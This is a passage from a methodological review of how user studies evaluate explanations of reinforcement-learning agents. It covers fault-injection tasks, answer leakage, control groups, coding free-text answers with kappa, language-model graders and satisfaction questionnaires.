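Researchers can also create the correct answer by introducing a fault themselves. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025), the researchers changed one thing in each of four scenarios so that an agent failed to make coffee or made it inefficiently. Seventy people watched videos of the agent and tried to identify what had gone wrong. The researchers invented recipes with ingredients such as lava and milk straight from a cow to keep participants from relying on what they knew about coffee.

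The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. Singh and colleagues add a second network that works in reverse, taking the outcome the user wanted and the action that leads to it, and generating a picture of the situation in which the agent would have taken that action. All participants saw the video and four snapshots from it. The 37 in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated picture of what the agent had expected the world to look like.

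For each scenario, participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so random guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

| What the researchers did | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
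| Obstructed an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The explanation group was ten times as accurate as blind guessing (6.25%) and about two and a half times as accurate as the group without explanations (26.5%). The second comparison is fairer, because a researcher who used blind guessing as the baseline would credit the explanations with everything participants had worked out from the video and four snapshots.

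The advantage was statistically significant in all four scenarios. Participants took no longer with explanations, spending 3.55 minutes on each scenario compared with 3.68 without. The explanation group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, whereas trust had not changed significantly in the StarCraft study.

The first scenario was by far the hardest. Only one of the 33 people without an explanation got it right, and nearly three in four people who saw the generated pictures still got it wrong. Guessing would have produced about two correct answers among the 33, but that difference is too small to mean much. People may have done poorly because they looked for a missing ingredient to explain the failed recipe, when the missing object had nothing to do with the recipe.

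Singh and colleagues deliberately used overfitted agents, each trained in a single unchanging world until it could cope with little else. They needed "unnaturally brittle" agents that would fail in a simple environment, because a more robust agent would have made the coffee despite the change to the kitchen. Each agent had worked before the change, so the researchers know that the change caused the failure. This also makes the diagnosis unusually simple. A robot in a real kitchen may fail because of several small problems at once, and there may be no changed object to find.

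The brittleness may also have helped the explanations. An agent trained in only one kitchen learns a definite position for the stove, but one trained in hundreds of kitchens might not, and the reverse network could then generate many different pictures. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the network depends on what the agent has seen in training, and that situations far from the agent's routine might require wider exploration.

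### When the explanation contains the answer

Another difficulty is that participants in the coffee study can find the fault by comparing two pictures, and may still have no idea how the agent chooses its actions. A participant who sees the stove on the left in the snapshot and on the right in the generated picture can conclude that somebody moved it. Understanding the agent hardly matters to the owner of a broken coffee robot, who needs to know what to put back. But the 64.9% is better evidence that people can use the pictures to find a fault than that they understand the agent.

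Gyevnar and Towers warn about this kind of leakage for several questions in their catalogue. If an explanation includes the agent's next action, people can answer the question about that action just by reading the explanation. A description of the goal likewise answers the question about the goal. Counterfactual methods usually output a change that would make the agent act differently, which is the answer to the question about changes.

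Leakage is a particular problem when it affects only one of the methods being compared. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, tested explanations of why a team of robots can't do its tasks in a certain order. A temporal query is a question about such an order, for instance why two robots don't remove an obstacle before one of them fights a fire. Each participant saw a plan the robots could complete, a plan they couldn't, and an explanation of what was wrong with the second. They then said whether a third plan was feasible, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure".

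In Boggess and colleagues' example, the second plan fails for two reasons. The robots must put out the fire before they remove the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help to rescue the victim. The third plan has the robots put out the fire first but sends robot I to the victim alone, so the correct answer is "no". The new method's explanation includes both reasons. The comparison method, which the researchers adapted from a single-agent method, includes only the first.

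Each of the 88 participants answered four questions with each method, in an order that varied between participants. They got an average of 3.1 right with the new explanations and 0.6 with the others. Someone choosing at random from the three options would get 1.3 right on average. The example suggests why participants did worse than chance with the other explanations. A careful reader who knows only that the fire comes first will see that the third plan obeys this rule, answer "yes", and be wrong. Some participants may also have chosen "not sure", which never counts as correct.

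Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that participants couldn't answer the example correctly without the missing reason, so the gap of 2.5 questions mostly confirms that people do better when they have the fact they need. That still favours complete explanations. The result is also weak evidence that an incomplete explanation can be worse than none, but establishing this would have required a group that received no explanation, and the study didn't include one.

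Participants rated the new explanations significantly higher for understanding, satisfaction, detail and usefulness in answering the questions. Completeness ratings did not differ significantly, although the comparison method's explanations were less complete. Boggess and colleagues point out that participants didn't know how many failures a plan contained, so they couldn't notice when a reason was missing.

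Researchers can keep people from copying answers out of an explanation by removing it before the test. In the StarCraft study, people saw explanations for one set of clips and made predictions about another. Researchers can also ask questions at a different level from the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers note that researchers can use sub-goal questions even when the explanation includes the next action or the final goal. Cutting the answer out of the explanation also prevents leakage, but researchers are then testing an explanation that no user will see.

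Researchers can check for leakage before they recruit participants. They give the explanation and the questions to a colleague who has never seen the agent, and ask which answers the colleague could copy from the explanation. For the delivery robot, "It will take the detour because the floor is wet" fails this check if the question is which way the robot will go in the same corridor, but passes if the question is about a dry corridor.

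### When people can answer without the explanation

People learn a lot about an agent by watching it. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports two human studies of a method that trains extra networks alongside the agent. Each network learns how strongly one source of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase, affects the agent in different places. The method then compares the agent's route with the one the user expected. A typical explanation is that going down would take the agent past dangerous blue obstacles, and that "going up feels safer".

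An earlier version of the paper, by Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), gives the design and numbers for a study with 81 participants. An agent had to cross a room to a green square, and participants predicted whether it would go up or down. Some of the coloured shapes in the room were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. In the first round, the researchers chose the dangerous shape only after each participant had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had a mistake to correct. The dangerous shape then stayed the same for two more rounds, and only those two rounds counted.

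After each round, every participant learned which way the agent had gone. The first group saw nothing else. The second group also saw an experiential explanation, the third saw a map of the rewards the agent expected from each position, and the fourth saw the average expected reward for each of the two routes.

| Explanation | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
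| Experiential | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Average reward for each route | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| Map of expected rewards | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |
| Blind guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Without any explanation, 55% of participants got both rounds right, more than twice the rate for blind guessing. They had seen where the agent went and drawn their own conclusions. Because people could predict this well just from watching, an explanation had little room to show an advantage. The experiential group still did significantly better than the group without explanations. The abstract in both versions of the paper also reports that the experiential group made better predictions than groups given other types of explanation, but in the 81-person study those differences were not statistically significant. With about 20 people per group and two questions each, only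 a large effect would have been statistically significant.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues also asked participants to write down the reasons for their predictions, and sorted the reasons by the kind of information people had used. In the experiential group, 71% used the kinds of information in the explanation, compared with 28% in the route-averages group and 21% in the map group. People in those last two groups relied heavily on what the agent had done before, much like people given no explanation. Correct predictions alone wouldn't have shown this, since someone who ignores the map and remembers the last round can still correctly answer "up".

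Guessing is easy when a question has only two possible answers, and much harder with the 16 combinations in the coffee study. Unfamiliar situations also make guessing harder, because a participant who assumes that the agent thinks like a person will often be wrong. The coffee study included lava for example, and Gyevnar and Towers propose some goals that no sensible soldier would have.

Researchers can also remove the easy questions, which make the effect of explanations look smaller. In the delivery robot test, people with explanations got 16 of 20 corridors right (80%) and people without got 13 (65%). Suppose that 12 of the corridors have dry floors and everybody gets them right. On the eight with puddles, the scores are then 4 and 1, or 50% and 12.5%.

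The researchers should identify the easy questions in a pilot with other people. If they wait for the main results and delete the questions on which the group without explanations did well, they will also delete some that those participants got right by luck, which will exaggerate the benefit of the explanations. The remaining questions are also harder than average, so a score of 50% on the questions about puddles doesn't mean that people will be wrong about half of the robot's trips.

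However carefully researchers select the questions, they still need a comparison group that gets no explanation. Its members see the same agent, answer the same questions and have the same common sense, so researchers can subtract the group's score to estimate how much the explanation helped. The comparison isn't perfect, because an explanation also gives people something extra to read or look at, which may hold their attention. Researchers who worry about this can give the comparison group equally long but uninformative text.

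### When the test repeats the lesson

Participants may also do well because they remember the examples. If an explanation shows the delivery robot making a two-step detour around one puddle, and the test repeats that situation, anyone who remembers the example will pass. A detour of three extra steps is not much better as a test, since "it avoids puddles" still gives the right answer. If the detour takes seven extra steps, the robot goes through the puddle, because the penalty is 7 for the detour and only 5 for the puddle. This question distinguishes participants who understand the trade-off from those who only remember that the robot avoids puddles.

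Madumal and colleagues divided their eight predictions in a similar way. In four, participants could use a causal chain they had already seen, although the numbers had changed. In the other four, the agent did something new, and participants had to combine chains from different examples. They did slightly worse on the new behaviour. The small drop suggests that they had learned more than a list of cases, but four predictions per person is weak evidence for this.

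In the study with the coloured shapes, participants had less to work out. The same shape was dangerous in both rounds that counted, so a participant who had read that blue was dangerous needed no other fact to answer both questions. The maps and averages didn't identify the dangerous shape. The experiential explanations may well have been better, but the test also suited them. A harder version could have added a second dangerous shape, or put the blue one on the only short route to the goal and asked whether the agent would take the risk.

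A test that draws on a large pool of questions is less likely to repeat them. In an example from outside RL, *SIMXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two chat systems that let people ask about a classifier trained on diabetes data. Both systems used the same classifier and the same underlying explanations. The older system used separate components to interpret questions and word replies, and SimXAI replaced these with a single language model.

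Thirty people used both SimXAI and an older system, in random order, and answered nine multiple-choice questions with each. The researchers sampled the questions from a pool they had written beforehand. The types of question stayed the same for both systems, but details such as the patient record changed, so participants couldn't reuse an answer from the first half. Participants got 92.1% right with SimXAI and 59.0% with the older system, and with SimXAI they needed about half as many turns of conversation for each correct answer.

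Nguyen and colleagues designed the questions so that the systems' explanations contained the answers. This suited their purpose, which was to find out whether people could get the information out of the system, but it would be a fault in a test of whether people can predict an agent. The 92.1% therefore measures how well the conversation works and can't be compared with the 64.9% from the coffee study.

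Using the same approach in RL, researchers could give each participant different questions of the same type. They would need enough questions per person, or enough people, for differences in difficulty to even out. A pool of next-action questions is easy to build, because researchers can make one from every state in a recording of the agent. Goal questions take more work, since each new goal requires training another agent.

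## Open questions and the scoring of free answers

A multiple-choice question covers only the ideas that the researchers had in mind when they wrote it, and people can tick the right answer for the wrong reason. If researchers instead ask people to describe in their own words how the delivery robot chooses a route, the answers reveal their wrong ideas and may also include correct ones that the researchers hadn't listed. But somebody has to read and score every description, and two readers may score the same one differently.

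### Turning sentences into data

Researchers usually begin with a list of codes, which are labels for single ideas, such as "mentions the wet tile". A coder attaches each code to every answer in which its idea appears, which shows what people talk about. A rubric sets out which ideas earn points and which errors lose them. The resulting score shows how close people came to a description that the researchers consider correct.

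A careful team works in this order:

1. The researchers read some of the answers and define each code, with one example that qualifies and one that narrowly fails.
2. Two coders practise on a few answers and discuss the results.
3. They score a fresh set separately, without knowing which explanation each participant saw.
4. They measure how often they agree.
5. They settle their disputes by discussion or ask a third person to decide, and rewrite any definition that keeps causing trouble.

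Suppose ten people answer the question "Why did the robot turn off the direct route?" Two coders apply a single code, "trade-off", to answers that compare the drawbacks of the puddle with those of the longer route.

| Answer | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| The puddle costs more than the two extra steps. | Yes | Yes |
| Going round is longer but cheaper than getting wet. | Yes | Yes |
| It loses 5 on the wet tile and only 2 by going further. | Yes | Yes |
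| Two more steps are a small price for staying off the puddle. | Yes | Yes |
| A longer dry trip was worth it. | Yes | No |
| The detour scores more points. | Yes | No |
| The floor was wet. | No | No |
| Robots can't get wet. | No | No |
| It was following the wall. | No | No |
| It has a parcel to deliver. | No | No |

The coders agree on 8 of the 10 answers, but they would have agreed on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

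κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each coder kept their own number of yeses but assigned them at random. Coder A said yes to 6 of the 10 answers and coder B to 4. At random, both would say yes to 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% and both would say no to 0.4 × 0.6 = 24%, so pₑ is 0.48. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

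The correction matters most for rare ideas. Suppose the coders search ten other answers for any mention of the robot's sensors, and each coder finds a mention in a different answer. They again agree on 8 of 10 answers, but pₑ is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. If a paper reports only "80% agreement", readers can't tell these two cases apart.

Both disputes in the table concern answers that only hint at a comparison. "A longer dry trip was worth it" mentions the length and the dryness, whereas "The detour scores more points" mentions neither. If the coders decide that an answer must name both sides, they will accept the first and reject the second. They should still report the kappa of 0.62, since almost any two people will agree once they have talked it through. Even a kappa of 1 would only show that they apply the definition in the same way. They could agree perfectly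 on a bad rubric if both wrongly believed that water damages the robot.

### Lay people describe an agent in 2019

An early RL study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), used both codes and a rubric. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game that the researchers had built for the study. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack something in one of the four quarters of the map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

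The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The control group saw only the game and the score. The saliency group also saw saliency maps of the scene. The rewards group saw bars that split the agent's expected score into six types, such as damage to an enemy fort or to a friendly one. Anderson and colleagues had trained a separate network for each type, so the value of an action is a simple sum:

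Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

The last group saw both the maps and the bars. At the end of the two-hour session, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions.

Two researchers separately coded 20% of the data with a list of 18 codes, and reached more than 80% agreement on the Jaccard index. The index is the number of cases where both coders applied a code, divided by the number where at least one did. For the ten robot answers it would be 4 out of 6, or 67%. It leaves out answers that neither coder marked and, unlike kappa, doesn't correct for chance. One researcher then coded the rest of the data alone.

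The rubric gave 25% for each of four basic ideas about the agent, including that it tries to maximise its score. Participants earned small bonuses for finer points, such as that the agent takes its future score into account, and lost a little for errors. Anderson and colleagues tried other sizes for the bonuses and deductions, and the comparisons between groups hardly changed.

People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Overall, participants who saw the bars also scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The effect of the maps was not significant (p = 0.086). But some of the bars' advantage may come from the rubric. In the tutorial, the researchers described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. A participant who remembered that phrase could mention maximising the score, which was worth a quarter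 of the marks, without working out much about the agent.

The codes gave a more detailed picture than the totals:

| Idea in the description | People who mentioned it | How many of them had seen the relevant explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent maximises its long-term score | 46 | 36 had seen the reward bars |
| It looks ahead to later situations | 13 | 9 had seen the reward bars |
| It expects penalties that it has no reason to expect | 8 | 8 had seen the reward bars |
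| It behaves differently when it is about to die | 15 | 10 had seen the saliency maps |

The eight people in the third row had found something like a bug. During training, the agent sometimes attacked its own side while exploring at random, and its estimates still included penalties for such attacks after it had stopped making them. Researchers would be unlikely to write a multiple-choice question about this unless they already knew about it. The other counts are less impressive, because roughly half the participants had seen each kind of explanation, so 9 out of 13 or 10 out of 15 could easily be luck. Anderson and colleagues also picked these four codes from the 18 because the codes revealed interesting differences.

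People who described the agent well did not always predict it well. Participants also had to predict each of the agent's 14 attacks before seeing the explanation. At three of the decision points, the group with both explanations had the lowest accuracy of the four groups, and the control group had the highest. Some people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen, while others complained that it was confusing. That group ran out of time at 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

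Even the highest-scoring description contained a doubtful claim. Its author wrote that the agent had decided to always attack the largest base with the most health. This is wrong as a rule for the whole game, because at two later decision points the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. The rubric rewarded correct ideas heavily and deducted little for mistakes, so a long answer with many ideas could score well despite such an error.

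### Ten codes for 240 explanations

Researchers can also collect free answers to find out what explanations should contain. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues' follow-up to their StarCraft II work, begins with such a study. Thirty people recruited through Mechanical Turk watched an agent play the game. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw explanations from the older method in the first StarCraft study, and ten saw causal explanations. In each of eight rounds, they then watched new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action and explained the behaviour in a text box, which produced 240 explanations. The researchers had excluded six other people for writing gibberish, writing fewer than three words or answering too fast.

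The researchers split each explanation into small pieces, labelled the pieces by hand, and went through the whole collection again to look for ideas they had missed. They ended up with ten codes:

| Code | What the coder looks for | Example from a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Something the agent does | "It will keep attacking" |
| Feature | A part of the game's state | Supply depots |
| Temporal | Anything to do with time | Training marines "right away" |
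| Objective | A short-term aim | Having an army quickly |
| Causality | One thing leading to another | "you need an army to attack" |
| Quantitative | A number | Two supply depots |
| Qualitative | An amount without a number | "enough healthy marines" |
| Uncertainty | A sign of doubt | "most likely" |
| Contrastive | One feature set against another | Two depots "but only 1 barrack" |
| Goal | What the agent is ultimately after | Destroying the enemy's base |

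Participants mentioned actions and features most often, followed by temporal references. They also often mentioned the agent's goal. Participants in all three groups mentioned causes, including those who had never seen a causal explanation.

The researchers drew their main conclusion from the temporal code. They noticed that people often explained an action by a later one that it makes possible, as when an agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. None of the eleven earlier explanation methods compared in the paper covers temporal references, so the researchers built one that names the later action, such as the attack that training a marine will enable. In a further test with 90 people, participants given the new explanations made significantly more correct choices than those given the older causal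 ones in only one of three scenarios, the one in which they had to cooperate with the agent.

The idea is sensible, but the codes support it less firmly than the paper suggests. The temporal code covers any reference to time, including words like "right away", so its frequency is not a count of opportunity chains. The participants had also just predicted the agent's next action on the same page, which would itself encourage them to write about the future. A group that explained the behaviour without making predictions would have shown how much this mattered. The method section mentions neither a second coder nor a measure of agreement, so a reader can't tell whether someone else would have found the same chains.

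The codes also don't record whether an explanation is correct. One participant wrote that the agent attacks because it wrongly believes attacking is the next step, and this counts as a mention of the goal whether or not the agent made a mistake. That suits a study of how people explain things, but researchers who want to know whether people understood the agent also need a rubric.

### Eight experts and a causal graph

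Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, asked people to write down causes and effects instead of a description in sentences. Their method learns from recordings of an agent which quantities in a game influence which others. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, the quantities are the numbers of each kind of unit and building. A global graph has an arrow for every influence the method detects across many games, for example from barracks to the light units they produce. A local model shows the influences at one moment and gives each arrow a strength. The arrows summarise the agent's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the arrows reproduce what happens inside its network.

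The researchers recruited eight experienced players through a mailing list for graduate students. Each had played strategy games for more than seven years, and they averaged over 1,000 hours of play. In Zoom sessions, they learned the rules of MicroRTS and some basics of causality, then passed a short quiz on their first attempt.

The players first watched a clip and wrote down each causal link they noticed, using quantities the researchers had provided and thinking aloud as they worked. They then compared their links with the global graph for the same game. Zhang and colleagues report comments on the graph, but no score for how well the players' links matched it. They could have calculated one with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of links found in both a player's list and the graph by the number found in either. That score would have measured agreement with the graph, but an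 expert who disagrees with the graph may be right.

The players then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. In one condition they had the local causal model but couldn't look back at earlier moments. In the other they could look back and had SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a decision, but no causal model. Every player worked in both conditions (a crossover design), with different questions in each. Players got 8 of 8 answers right with the causal model and 4 of 8 without it.

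How strong is this result? Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small tables, asks how often chance alone would divide the answers so unevenly. Of the 16 answers, 4 were wrong, and all 4 came from the condition without the causal model. If the condition made no difference, the probability of that would be

C(8, 4) / C(16, 4) = 70 / 1,820 = 0.038

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, with all 4 errors in the other condition. This doubles the probability to 0.077, or about 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05.

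Even the 0.08 from Fisher's test assumes that the 16 answers are independent, but they came from eight people who each worked in both conditions, and a strong player is more likely to be right in both. A paired test, which compares each player's results across the two conditions, would be more suitable. The totals suggest that each player answered one question per condition. If so, four players did better with the causal model and none did worse, and an exact paired test gives 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The questions also differed, so a player who happened to get the easier one with the causal model would seem to have benefited from the model.

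Leakage may also have helped. In one of the two sample questions, players had to say which type of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. The local model consists of arrows from one type of unit to another, so a player could look for the answer among the arrows that start at the enemy's heavy units.

Afterwards, the players rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

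| Statement | Global graph | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| The explanations helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| I was satisfied with the explanations | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| They included enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| I am confident that the agents will act in accordance with them | – | 4.38 |
| I can anticipate the agents' next moves | – | 4.00 |
| The explanations are consistent with the agents' strategies | – | 4.75 |

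Six of the nine averages are above 4, two are exactly 4 and one is below. The main text puts every trust rating above 4, but the appendix gives exactly 4.00 for anticipating the agents' moves. This is the local model's lowest rating, although the players had just used it to make their predictions without an error. With eight people, an average moves by 0.25 if two of them change their answer by one point in the same direction. The players didn't rate the SHAP values, so there are no ratings to compare these with.

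The players' comments are probably the most useful part of the study. One player, E5, saw two arrows in the local model showing that heavy units and ranged units each reduced the other, and took this for a contradiction. After the experimenter explained it, E5 recognised a trade-off, since the agent can't spend the same resources on both. The rating of 4.63 for understanding doesn't reflect this difficulty, and users without an experimenter to help them might never resolve it. E5 also missed the strengths of the arrows in the global graph, which may explain the rating of 3.75 for enough information. When Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter statistical threshold, both arrows between heavy and ranged units disappeared from an example of the global graph, so the trade-off E5 came to accept may not be a stable part of the agent's behaviour.

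Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say in a footnote that they did not design it for statistical comparison. They quote four of the eight players and don't describe a procedure for coding the comments, so the other four may have been less enthusiastic. The study gives good reasons to run a larger one.

### Language models as graders

Coding by hand takes a long time. For 240 explanations and ten codes, a coder makes 2,400 decisions, and a second coder makes them all again. Researchers can instead ask a large language model to read each answer and return a score. To do this for people's descriptions of an agent, they would take the following steps:

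1. Two people score a sample by hand and settle the rubric.
2. The researchers give the model the question, the facts about the agent, the rubric and one answer, without revealing the participant's group. They ask for a score and for the words in the answer that justify it.
3. They keep the same model, prompt and settings for the whole study.
4. They compare the model's scores with human scores on answers that nobody used to develop the prompt, and report the agreement for each criterion and each group.

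The recent tests on explanations come from outside RL. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade explanations of classifiers and of programs that predict numbers. Each prompt gave the model a role, such as a manager or an end user with no technical background, along with the prediction task, the name of the explanation method and the explanation. They asked the model to rate the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities and give a reason for each rating. To check the results, they had 48 people rate six explanations of one case about customers leaving a phone company. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

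The ratings for faithfulness were much less convincing. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared them with a test that removes the inputs an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the program's output changes. A faithful explanation should produce a large change. The correlation was −0.13, so the ratings were almost unrelated to the test results and tended to be slightly higher when the change was smaller. The grader had only text and could not run the program. It could identify the method that produced each explanation, and the method accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness ratings, so the ratings may just reflect the methods' reputations.

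In other tests, agreement between models and people depended on the criterion. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compares model graders with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. The models and people agreed closely on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful next step, but less on whether it was brief enough, which the people also disagreed about among themselves. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) evaluates explanations of how neural networks work internally. Its researchers used two graders and kept the lower score to avoid giving too much credit. For one criterion, whether a plan for checking the explanation was sound, kappa between the people and the graders was only 0.48, and the researchers left that criterion out of their official results.

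Specialist knowledge is another difficulty. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), models judged whether passages from court documents justified a predicted outcome. Most agreed with a legal expert at a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4, which researchers usually call fair agreement. The sample was only 30 documents, so these figures are unreliable.

Using several graders doesn't guarantee a better result, because they can agree with each other without reliably matching human ratings. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three models rated how trustworthy other models' explanations of their own answers were. Two of them agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.86, while the third's ratings were unrelated to either's. None of the three matched the ratings from a user study to a statistically significant degree.

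Model graders may also have the same weaknesses as human raters. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), the ratings of explanations correlated with word count for both people (0.46) and models (0.51). A high correlation between model and human ratings can therefore arise because both rate long answers higher.

None of these studies had a model grade people's descriptions of an RL agent. The closest is *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), which compares human and automatic scores for interpretive answers written by five language models. The human and automatic scores broadly rose and fell together but differed in size. With five models, none of the correlations reported for accuracy and nuance was statistically significant.

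### Fluent failures and moving errors

More precise evidence about graders' mistakes comes from studies of a different task, in which a model reads a record of an agent's work and judges whether the agent succeeded. These studies don't test explanations, but the researchers can check the grader against a recorded outcome, such as whether a customer's booking exists.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had three people rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying, almost the same rate as in the whole sample (57.3%). Two language models gave satisfaction ratings that correlated above 0.8 with the human ones, and so made the same mistake. A grader that also saw the task and the agent's actions did better. In a larger set of conversations, 40% had failed, but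 only 20% of those the grader accepted had. The equivalent for descriptions of the delivery robot is to give the grader the robot's rewards and recorded routes. Without them, it may give full marks to "the robot weighs the long-term consequences of each route and avoids areas that it associates with danger", which sounds expert but fits almost any agent.

A better rubric may help. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used runs with known outcomes to revise a rubric automatically. The grader passed 11.5% of failed runs with the revised rubric, compared with 17.3% with a general rubric. But the entire difference came from three runs, and the improvement in overall agreement was not statistically significant.

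A grader can also make different mistakes about different systems. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave the work of 35 coding agents to the same three graders, with a fixed prompt. The graders accepted failed work more often when it came from more capable agents, even on the same tasks, so their errors didn't cancel out when Li compared agents.

The same thing could happen to participants' answers, because people who have read an explanation tend to borrow its vocabulary. Suppose half the answers about the delivery robot are right in both the explanation group and the comparison group. The grader accepts 90% of the right answers in each group. It accepts 10% of the wrong ones in the comparison group, but 30% in the explanation group, where the wrong answers sound better:

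| | Comparison group | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really right | 50% | 50% |
| Right answers accepted | 45% | 45% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% | 15% |
| Total that the grader accepts | 50% | 60% |

The explanation seems to be worth ten percentage points and is worth nothing. Researchers might try to correct the scores by marking some answers from the comparison group by hand and using the grader's error rates there for both groups:

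corrected share = (share accepted − wrong answers accepted) / (right answers accepted − wrong answers accepted)

In this formula, the last two quantities are rates among the right and the wrong answers. For the explanation group it gives (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 62.5%, which is even further from the truth. Li found the same effect with the coding agents, where correcting a new version's scores with the old version's error rates raised the average error of the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, although that estimate was unstable. Researchers who use a language model to grade free answers therefore need to mark a sample from every group by hand, and do so again whenever they test a new explanation.

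## People's ratings and whether they match their answers

Several studies have collected both ratings and answers from the same participants, and the ratings often didn't match the answers. If the people who gave high ratings also understood the agent, researchers could skip the test and collect only ratings, which is much easier because it requires neither a recording of the agent nor a marking scheme.

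### Two questionnaires with almost the same items

Gyevnar and Towers note, with some disapproval, that researchers who collect ratings often follow the recommendations of Robert Hoffman and colleagues. Hoffman's group developed two questionnaires with DARPA funding and published the current versions in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023).

The first is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. It defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system. Participants say on a scale from 1 to 5 how far they agree with seven statements. For the delivery robot, the statements would be that the explanation:

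- lets them know how the robot works
- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the robot
- is useful to their goals
- shows them how accurate the robot is

The second is the Explanation Goodness Checklist, which has seven yes-or-no items. Six cover the same topics as the scale. The seventh, on whether the explanation shows how trustworthy the system is, replaces the scale's item about the user's goals.

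Researchers use the checklist to judge an explanation by reading it, and they should not be the people who built the system. Participants fill in the scale after they have worked with the system and received its explanations. A researcher and a participant can both use their questionnaires correctly and still rate the same explanation differently. Given "The wet tile costs 5 and the detour costs 2", an outside researcher might tick "sufficiently complete", while a cleaner who doesn't know what the 5 refers to might rate it 2 out of 5.

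Neither instrument has been tested much. The 2023 article mentions only "small-scale, targeted studies", and the figures are in an earlier preprint, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). For that preprint, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of DARPA-funded researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. About 72% to 80% of the verdicts were "essential" or "useful", depending on the raters' background. Many raters found a statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the team dropped it. The 2023 version also leaves out a statement about knowing when to trust the system, though later studies such as *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) still use that statement.

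Hoffman and colleagues then checked whether the items were consistent with one another, and report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest. Among later studies outside RL, *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports 0.75 and *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* reports 0.91. These values are respectable, but alpha doesn't show what the items have in common, and it would be just as high if everyone were rating how politely the explanation was worded.

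A more informative test is whether good explanations score higher on the scale than bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as how a car's cruise control works. The researchers made the bad versions sparse and added irrelevant details and some errors. The good versions averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not significant (p just under 0.08). The printed test statistic, F = 0.455, would give a p-value of about 0.53, so it is probably a misprint for 4.55. The average of 42.75 is also odd, because eight items scored from 1 to 5 can't add up to more than 40.

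Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, which goes further than this evidence supports. Their bad explanations also had flaws that a reader could notice. It is harder to spot an explanation that reads well but is empty or wrong. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page from a collection of explainable-AI tools, says that data on the checklist's reliability "would be of value".

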